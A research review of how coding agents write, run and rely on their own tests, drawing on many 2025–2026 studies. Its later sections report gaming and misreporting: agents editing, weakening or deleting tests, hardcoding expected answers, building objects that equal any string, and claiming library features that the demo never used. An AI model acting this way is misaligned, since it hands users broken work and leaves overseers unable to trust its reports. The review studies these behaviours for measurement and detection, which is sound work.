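Faulty tests do less harm when the model uses them to choose among finished programs. With ten programs per exercise, picking the one that passed the most UTGen tests raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on HumanEval from 82% to 88%. A wrong expected output counts against all the correct programs equally, so it often leaves their ranking unchanged, and it can't lead the model to break any of them.

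### Checking programs and tests against each other

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already used self-written tests for this kind of choice. A model writes many programs and many tests for the same task, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A group of two programs that pass the same three tests scores 6, while a group of one program that passes four tests scores 4. CodeT then submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

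Selecting programs by their agreement with self-written tests raised an early OpenAI code model's accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, but only from 0.7% to 2.1% on hard competition problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses agreement between programs and tests to discard invalid tests.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other, which is false when many of them share a misreading of the request. Suppose a request says that a discount applies to orders "over £100", and the model often takes this to include an order of exactly £100. If 30 programs and 8 tests treat that order correctly, while 40 programs and 12 tests share the misreading, the correct group scores 240 (30 × 8) on those tests and the wrong group scores 480 (40 × 12), so CodeT would submit a wrong program. Voting on expected outputs would also fail here, because it removes occasional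 mistakes but keeps any that the model makes most of the time.

### When the test comes after the code

A model can also carry a mistake from its own program into its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and left out those with the most obvious bugs. They then asked each model for tests, either later in the same conversation as the faulty program, much as in an agent's normal work, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. The tests detected 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25% when written in a new one.

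A fault counted as detected only if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. It counted as reached if some test input made the two programs behave differently, whether or not a test detected it. Tests written from the description alone often reached fewer faults than tests by models that had seen the program, but detected more. The most likely explanation is that models that had seen the program wrote its wrong behaviour into the expected outputs. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran could explain the difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that the share of a buggy program's code that tests run is a poor predictor of whether they will detect its bug.

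This seems to conflict with the results of Prasad and colleagues, whose models wrote more usable tests when they saw the faulty program. The instructions probably explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues asked for a test that the program would fail, which implied that it had a bug. Konstantinou and colleagues asked for tests without saying that the program was wrong. Seeing the code may help a model write tests when the prompt implies there is a bug, but may mislead the model if it treats the code as correct.

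### What a shared misreading does to a pass

Suppose that half of the wrong programs in the running example rest on a misreading that the agent's tests share. Those programs always pass, and the other wrong ones still pass 20% of the time, so the overall rate for wrong programs is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

At that rate, as in the earlier calculations, a program has a 78% chance of being correct after a pass and 37% after a failure. Smaller shares of misreadings also matter:

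| Wrong programs that rest on a shared misreading | Wrong programs that pass | Correct after a pass | Correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 91% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% | 88% | 24% |
| 25% | 40% | 84% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% | 78% | 37% |

With the costs used earlier, asking for the external verdict is worthwhile when the program's chance of being correct is between 25% and 90%. After a pass, the chance drops into that range once about 4% of wrong programs come from a misreading that the tests share. After a failure, it rises into that range once the share exceeds 12.5%. An agent that has measured its tests' error rates on clearly worded tasks could therefore be far too confident in their results on ambiguous ones.

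More tests based on the same reading of the description wouldn't help, and requiring a program to pass two such suites would leave the figure at 78%. Starting a fresh conversation removes mistakes the model picked up from its code, but the model may well misread an ambiguous description the same way again.

### Current coding agents

Today's agents write much more thorough tests than the models in the early experiments. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The agents' tests ran 87% to 93% of the code, compared with 76% for the human tests.

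Pasternak and colleagues also inserted small bugs into each project, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many the tests caught:

| Project size (lines of code) | Human tests | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 67% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| 1,000–5,000 | 62% | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 57% | 75% | 65% | 55% |

The agents' lead over human-written tests shrank as projects grew. On the largest projects, which are still small by commercial standards, Codex fell just below the human tests. Part of the lead came from the agents writing more tests. A typical human-written test covered 8.5 lines of code and a typical Claude Code test covered 2.2, though a typical Codex test covered 11.6.

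These scores measure how well tests protect code that already works, which is easier than judging new code. The agents had to write tests that passed on the existing program, so they could run it to get the expected outputs. If the program had a bug, the tests could end up requiring the wrong output. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found faulty expected results in 11% of them. In one run, the agent noticed that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr², twice the correct value, but its final test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2. Its instructions were to leave the code alone and finish with a passing suite, which made it hard to test for the correct area.

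Agents do very well at writing tests when the expected outputs come from another source. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming competition site. Each agent saw the problem and one correct solution, but not the site's hidden tests. The expected outputs came from agreement among eight human solutions that the site had accepted, and a separate program rejected inputs that broke the problem's rules.

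Xie and colleagues ran the tests on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted as correct. Codex's tests exposed 589 wrong submissions, and five agents' tests together exposed 906, or 4.4%. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, each agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the share of bugs caught by the official tests, while the same number of random inputs fell 10.9 points short. On 41 newer problems from another site, Codeforces, 50 inputs from an agent caught 95% of a pool of 63 wrong programs, and the best earlier method caught 81%. The methods being compared had found the bugs in that pool, so these percentages can be used to rank the methods but not to tell what share of all bugs each would catch.

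The Codeforces experiment also gives some evidence of how often programs written by language models share mistakes. Xie and colleagues compared these programs' answers with those of the human solutions on 1,795 inputs. On 15 of them, under 1%, more of the model-written programs agreed on a different answer than on the human one, and the humans were right every time. Competition problems have unusually precise descriptions, so shared mistakes are probably more common when models work from ordinary bug reports.

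Without a trusted source of expected outputs, an agent's own tests are a much weaker check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the previous one had left, and checked every result with hidden tests. The agents handed in their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. When models reviewed a finished implementation and judged whether it was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one round of repair when told only that their work had failed verification, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed.

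An agent's tests can also be too narrow. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build features in stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code, and didn't show them the hidden test results. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

Of the later stages that failed, 73% contained a defect from an earlier stage. The agents' tests rarely revisited earlier stages, and in 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the error. A correct test of the new stage could pass while the feature as a whole was broken.

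## Records of how coding agents write and use their own tests

In the experiments above, researchers asked models for tests, but in ordinary work the agent decides whether to write a test, when to run it, and what to do about the result. Scaffolds log every command, so researchers can study these decisions. Public code repositories also hold the tests that agents submitted with their work.

### Test files on SWE-bench Verified

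Chen and colleagues analysed 5,000 runs by six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Of these runs, 3,000 used mini-SWE-agent with its standard prompt, which advises the model to test edge cases but doesn't require it to. The other 2,000 used altered prompts. The researchers counted any new file an agent created as a test file if it had a conventional test name, such as test_parser.py.

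These are the results with the standard prompt. The last two columns are averages over the issues on which the model wrote at least one test file:

| Model | Issues with a test file | Issues solved | Assertions per issue | Prints per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
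| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

The three models that solved the most issues also wrote test files least often. This is poor evidence against test files, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing the issues each model solved with those it didn't is more informative, and the rates of writing test files were similar for both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 85% of the issues it solved and 80% of those it didn't, and for Kimi K2 Thinking both figures were about 98%. However, agents ran their tests more often on the issues they failed to solve, as noted in the introduction.

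An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and reports an error if it is false, while a print only displays a value. The test files contained 44,196 prints of values from the running program and 8,796 assertions, about five prints for every assertion. About three quarters of the prints displayed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object. Of the assertions, 57% checked for one exact value, and only 5% accepted a range, an approximate value or an expected error.

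So agents seem to use test files largely to see what a program does. This makes sense when the agent doesn't yet know the right answer, and it avoids writing a wrong expected output into a test, the fault that led GPT-4o to break correct programs in the self-debugging experiments. But an agent that prints a result and decides it looks right has also made a judgment, which counts of prints and assertions don't measure. Chen and colleagues counted statements in the text of the files, so a print inside a loop counts once, and so does a line that never ran.

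### Prompts for and against test files

For the altered prompts, Chen and colleagues told two models that seldom or only sometimes wrote test files to write at least one per issue, and told two that nearly always wrote them to write none. They then compared each model with its own earlier runs on the same 500 issues:

| Model | Instruction | Issues where the agent started or stopped writing test files, as told | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens |
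|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 466 | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 184 | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 340 | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 373 | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −33% |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant, but writing no test files greatly reduced token use. Kimi K2 Thinking's input tokens per solved issue fell from about 1.05 million to 0.56 million.

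GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. These 54 changes can't all be attributed to the test files, because models vary from run to run and each prompt had only one run per issue. In the published counts for all four comparisons, the outcome changed on 15.8% of the issues where the agent started or stopped writing test files as told, and on 12.5% of the issues where it wrote a test file both times or neither time. Based on this rough check, most of the changes are probably ordinary variation.

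The intervals are too wide to show that test files are useless. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval includes a loss of 32 issues out of 500. Together, the two models told to write no test files solved 22 fewer issues out of 1,000, which could be chance or a real loss of about two percentage points. Chen and colleagues also caution that some of the earlier runs used a different release of the scaffold or a different route to the model, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference in outcomes or tokens.

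The prompts also didn't stop agents from testing. An agent that writes no test file can still run the project's existing tests, or run a few lines of Python from the command line and read the output. Chen and colleagues didn't count these inline checks, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its work a good deal while leaving almost no test files. They also left to future work the question of which outputs led an agent to change its mind. The comparison suggests that many test files have a low value of information for these models, at least when other checks remain available.

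In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified, by Claude Code and by three models in mini-SWE-agent, for scripts almost identical to ones the agent had already written. Of the inline scripts they found, 81% to 93% displayed information about the running program without a pass or fail condition. These figures leave out scripts that agents wrote only once, but they fit the pattern in the test files.

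### Whether a passing check concerns the bug

An agent's code can pass a test that tells the agent nothing about the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a function that formats dates wrongly for some countries. The agent edits the function and tests that its output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

In 643 runs on 110 bugs, Xu and Wu recorded every check that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran after their first edit. They then reran each check on the original faulty code and on the human developer's fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare this way, 46% gave no information about the bug. In 24% of the runs where the researchers did not intervene, every passing check behind the final patch was of this kind. Many of these checks do confirm that the edit broke nothing else, but an agent that treats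 them as proof of a repair is overconfident.

Xu and Wu also tested messages sent to agents while they worked. They gave one group a general reminder to reconsider its evidence and told another whether its passing check also passed on the faulty code. Compared with the reminder, this information cut the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9), with no detectable change in the share of bugs fixed. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone cut the share of runs without relevant evidence by 7.5 points, and the extra information had no measurable further effect. When agents received no messages but worked in a scaffold with separate stages for planning, editing and verifying, only 8% of runs ended without relevant evidence, so the problem depends partly on the scaffold.

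Tests can also keep bad code from being removed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulates an automatic clean-up of 6,724 successful patches, reverting an edit if the tests still pass without it. Of 2,717 unneeded edits, 617 remained because reverting them made the agent's own tests fail. Those tests in effect required the edits, much as tests written after a faulty program tend to copy its behaviour.

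A pass is also uninformative when a test's assertions are too weak. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, reports that the strongest models mainly test expected cases, often with assertions that also pass on deliberately broken code. In one task, the reference tests deleted messages and checked that the mailbox had gone from three messages to one. The agent's tests ran the same function but would have passed even if the function had done nothing.

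### What agents do when a test fails

An agent is sometimes right to disregard a failing test. The expected output may be wrong, the test may check for behaviour that the task is meant to change, or the computer may lack a package that the test needs. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code ran the same test eight times without changing its patch and got the same module error each time, which was no evidence about the patch. In 50% to 83% of issues, depending on the model and scaffold, the agent reran a test on unchanged code at least once. Common reasons were that the agent did not know how to run the project's tests, lost part of the output, or got stuck on the same diagnosis.

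An agent may also say that a test was failing before it started. It could easily check this by running the test on the starting code, but agents rarely do. In the experiment described earlier, where ten agents built features in stages, Wang and colleagues found 367 stages that ended with a failing test. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had checked this on the starting code in only 23.

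Not checking an explanation is careless, but the explanation may still be true. Of the stages that ended with a failing test, 45% still passed the hidden tests for the new feature, so some of the dismissed failures may well have been irrelevant. The hidden tests don't show how many of the other 298 explanations were wrong, because the agent's edit can break something else even if the feature works, and the feature can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's test. Three language models assigned the labels by reading the logs, and a researcher who labelled a sample without seeing theirs agreed with them on the evidence for a dismissal in 41 of 44 cases.

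A passing test was hardly better evidence than a failing one. Of the stages that ended with a pass, 53% passed the hidden tests. The agents' last test run passed on about 77% of correct stages and about 70% of wrong ones, compared with 90% and 20% in the running example. Ignoring a failure does little harm on average here, but only because the tests are so weak.

Unfair hidden tests are unlikely to explain why code that passes an agent's own tests fails the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specification stated the failed expectation in 34 of these stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the expectation followed from the code the agent had started with.

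Agents can also trust a test too much. On a task in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark where agents look for bugs in a program by using it, Claude Opus 5 found a wrongly empty sidebar. It concluded that this was intended because the project's unit tests checked that the sidebar did not update.

Rewriting a failing test is also sometimes correct. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines how agents update a project's tests after its code has changed. In one case, a 12-line change to jsoup, a Java library for web pages, altered the correct output and made three tests fail. All three agent set-ups correctly updated the expected outputs. Finding tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour was harder. Codex CLI relied on failures to find tests to update, and stopped once all the tests passed and ran enough of the code, so it could not detect these.

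*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes less defensible rewriting. On its fourth attempt, an agent assigned to repair failing tests replaced a strict equality check with a weaker condition. In another set of tests, after several failed attempts to repair one test, it removed that test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. The case study attributes both changes to the agent not knowing what behaviour the tests were meant to protect, and recommends that a person approve such changes.

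This shows that agents sometimes weaken or delete tests to get a pass, but a single case study can't show how often. The evidence on dismissal is broader, covering ten agents, but it is unclear which dismissals were mistakes. To find out, someone would have to rerun each dismissed test on the original code and on a correct solution, as Xu and Wu did for passing tests.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

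A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which developers usually review before accepting. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

They then measured coverage, the share of the agent's new or changed lines that at least one test runs. For this they needed accepted pull requests from projects that they could build, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where the agent had changed tests, they measured coverage with and without those changes:

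| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| **All accepted pull requests measured** | 213 | 1,664 |
| Agent's lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| **Those that also changed tests** | 64 | 605 |
| Average coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests where they raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 65% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the agent's lines, so they could pass whatever those lines did. A reviewer therefore learns little from an agent's statement that all the project's tests still pass, unless those tests run the new code.

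The agents' own tests raised coverage of their new code on average, but many pull requests had no gain. For Java, this is partly because existing tests already ran every new line in many cases. That explains few of the Python pull requests without a gain. About three quarters of those did add tests, but the tests ran code other than the lines the agent had just written. Error handling had the least coverage. Tests did not run 81% of the agents' new Python lines for catching errors and 86% of the Java ones, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

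Coverage is an upper limit on what tests can detect, because a test can run a line without checking its result, as in the mailbox example. The figures also leave out anything an agent tried but didn't submit. Low coverage may be due more to the projects than to the agents, and Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison.

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compare accepted Java pull requests with and without traces of a coding agent. Of the 114,134 pull requests they analysed from 391 projects, 18,375 had such traces. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference between the two groups in how well tests covered changes to the program. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agent-supported tests covered 11 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but this result comes from just 11 projects.

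Across all projects, 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, compared with 59.4% of human ones. But projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent. If 60% of a project's human pull requests changed tests, about 71% of comparable agent-supported ones would.

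The agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. The odds of a deletion were between 0.51 and 0.77 times the human odds, depending on the kind of pull request. This is evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete inconvenient tests in deployed work, but it isn't conclusive, because developers may have rejected or corrected the worst cases before accepting the code. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in a small group of Java pull requests, those where the test changes didn't increase coverage even though there was room to. Some of those deletions may have been legitimate, for example if the agent had removed the feature that a test covered.

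### Mocks

Many programs depend on something slow or unpredictable, such as a database or web service. A test can replace it with a mock, a stand-in that returns answers chosen by the test's author. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let the author test what happens when a service is down.

Mocks can also make a test pass without exercising the real system. Suppose a function gets an exchange rate from a web service and converts a price. The test uses a mock that always returns a field called "rate" with the value 1.10. The function reads that field and computes the right price, so the test passes. If the real service calls the field "value", the function will fail every time it is used, but the test will still pass. When an agent writes both the function and the mock, one wrong assumption about the service is likely to end up in both. The test is then biased in the same way as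 a test based on the same misreading of a bug report as the code it checks.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1.25 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with configuration files for coding agents. Of these commits, 48,563 named an agent as author or co-author. Tests were changed in 23% of the agents' commits and 13% of the others. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

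The difference is smaller within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits and enough testing to compare, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible.

They identified mocks by searching the test code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", which was correct in 94 of 100 commits they checked by hand. A commit counted if it introduced at least one new such name. A commit that adds a whole new test is more likely to introduce one than a commit that changes an old test, and the Java pull requests suggest that agents add whole new tests more often. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of testing work agents do.

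Hora and Robbes didn't judge whether each mock was necessary or whether it hid a bug, so over-mocking remains a suspicion. Some projects ask for mocks. The home-automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that changed its tests added mocks. The browser-automation project browser-use tells agents never to mock anything except the language model, and only five agent commits there added mocks. Three of those concerned the language model, and the other two appeared to break the rule.

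## Experiments in which passing the tests and doing the task come apart

In most recorded runs, a program that does what the user asked also passes the tests, so the logs rarely show which goal the agent was pursuing. Some experiments separate the two goals with tests that leave out part of the request or contradict it.

### A library the tests did not cover

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, let agents run the deciding tests as often as they liked, then examined a part of the job that those tests didn't measure. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web-page components. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the keyboard. The original uses the React web framework, and the agents had to produce a version in another framework, Angular, as a library that programmers could use in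 their own pages. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". The original's code served as the specification, which left little room to misread the request.

Each of the 222 deciding tests operates the table in a browser and checks one behaviour against the original. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests run on a demo page. Developers normally build such a page from the library, and in that case a pass is good evidence that the library works. But the tests also pass if the agent writes the sorting and selecting code directly into the demo page and never uses the library.

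The experiment used two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result but not its code, and the prompt told them to treat the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the prompt omitted this caution and told them to finish once the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

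Ma and colleagues then audited the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a feature as detached if the library had no working code for it, or if the demo used its own copy and never called the library's.

| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run | Detached features in each run (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
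| | Yes, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Yes, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Yes, with the caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| | Yes, without the caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the behaviours. They had relied on their own unit tests, which never operated the table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided its unit tests were enough. These scores are approximate because the agents supplied no demos, so Ma and colleagues had to write one for each library. One demo at first supplied behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

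Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests used them, and all 11 scored 221 or 222. Seven of these runs had detached features, 20 in total. The library contained code for 12 of these features that the demo never called, and had no working code for the other eight. One GPT-5.5 run wrote a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the reusable parts it had built.

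To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled library features one at a time and reran the tests, a procedure called ablation. Disabling the 12 unused features changed no results. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, disabling the resizing code broke 12 of the 29 resizing tests, and two similar controls broke 15 and 7 of 34 navigation tests. The ablation shows that the scores contain no information about the unused code. Ma and colleagues didn't write new demos for the libraries containing that code, so some of those libraries may work as well as the ones that scored 148 to 189.

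All five GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests had at least three detached features, with or without the caution. Only two of Claude's six such runs had any, both without the caution. If the two agents were equally prone to the problem, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

The remaining GPT-5.5 run opened the test tool's help page once and never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes and produced a library but no demo. Once Ma and colleagues had supplied a demo, the library passed 161 tests, which is in the range of the runs without access to the tests. This fits their view that the problem starts when an agent uses the tests, not merely when it has them, though one short run is weak evidence.

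Ma and colleagues conclude that no agent used the tests in the way the cautious prompt asked. That seems too harsh on Claude, because the tests improved the library the user had asked for. In its three runs with that prompt, Claude put all four features in the library and passed every test, whereas its runs without access to the tests passed 165 to 189. Claude's runs with the cautious prompt did omit things that no test measured, such as the file needed to publish the library and its own unit tests.

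With one task and three runs per condition, the experiment can show that this failure happens but gives little evidence of how often. The task also makes the failure unusually easy, because the tests run on the demo and the user wants the library. The hidden tests on SWE-bench Verified run the same code that the agent edits, so this gap doesn't arise there. Even for libraries, evaluators can close the gap fairly easily by building their own demo from the delivered library and testing that.

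### Tests that contradict the task

Unlike the tests in the table, which were correct but incomplete, those in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) are deliberately wrong. Zhong and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the tests so that no program could both follow the description and pass. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. For example, in a task to recognise prime numbers, the expected output for 7 might be "not prime". In the "conflicting" version, an added assertion contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to give two different results. An agent can pass only by departing from the description or changing the tests, so the share of tasks it passes is called its cheating rate.

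The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a report of failures after each attempt. The prompt told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. These are cheating rates on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | One-off | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
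| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | – |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where each problem fits in a single file. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off problems there.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer, or counting calls so that the same input could give different results. In one *ImpossibleBench* example, two assertions required the same error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any string.

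Some of what counts as cheating here isn't deceptive. In another example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in scikit-learn, then found that an altered test still failed. It confirmed with a separate script that the test was wrong, corrected it despite an instruction to leave the tests alone, and said so in its final message.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the benchmark's alterations also broke 54 of the 348 one-off test files for SWE-bench and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones, for example by leaving code that doesn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had kept only altered tests that failed on the correct program, but this check couldn't catch broken files, because a test file that can't run always fails. An agent that edited such a file may just have been trying to make it run.

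### What lowers the cheating rate

Prompt wording made a large difference on short problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

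Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them to pass, though the agents could still tailor their code to the tests.

Giving agents a way to stop also reduced cheating. By default, an agent had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and was told each time a submission failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no acceptable way to stop.

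Repeated feedback had a modest effect in the other direction. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the share of ordinary SWE-bench tasks solved from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), users pressed coding agents over many rounds to raise a visible score. GPT models exploited the evaluation in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%, mostly by copying the answers used for scoring or training on them. The first exploit typically came in round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models, so an experiment that stopped after a few rounds would have missed much of this behaviour.

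### Later models

*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives rates for newer Claude models on the SWE-bench version. It also tested whether notes kept in an agent's memory from earlier, harmless work affect cheating. These rates leave out runs that reached the limit of 300 messages:

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
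| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

The newest models in the table cheated least, but the notes raised the cheating rate for four of the five. Claude Opus 4.8 edited the tests in 68% of all its sessions with notes and 21% of those without. A model's rate on this benchmark therefore depends partly on what else is in its memory, so rates from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

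Some agents treat an impossible task as broken and openly repair it, so *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that looked possible. The user plainly expected independent work, but each task included a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file with another candidate's answers or, in the software category, an existing fix in the project's version history. Overall scores for nine agents, averaged over ten categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The benchmark covers much more than software tests, but it is good evidence that current agents still differ greatly and that they don't cheat only on impossible tasks.

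### Detecting reward hacking

Researchers usually call this cheating reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. A pass on an impossible task is enough to reveal it, but on ordinary tasks someone has to distinguish cheats from honest solutions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of doing this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers kept up to ten tests per problem hidden.

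On the 145 problems with fair tests, outright reward hacking was rare. Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code on 0.7% of problems, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of problems. One solved small inputs correctly but printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually the right answer.

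In the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. In one, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer. Every pair (A, 1) meets them for the first sample input, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). On these nine problems, the three agents wrote the tests' expected answers into their code four, three and two times respectively.

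**Held-out tests** worked as a rough filter. Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too, because those tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Some agents hardcoded answers to a few visible tests but still failed others, so checking only programs that passed the visible tests would have missed the hardcoding.

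**Edit detection** was the least useful. It found one edit to the test script, made by Gemini CLI, but the agent's program was also correct under the original script. It also found five cases in which Gemini CLI deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up.

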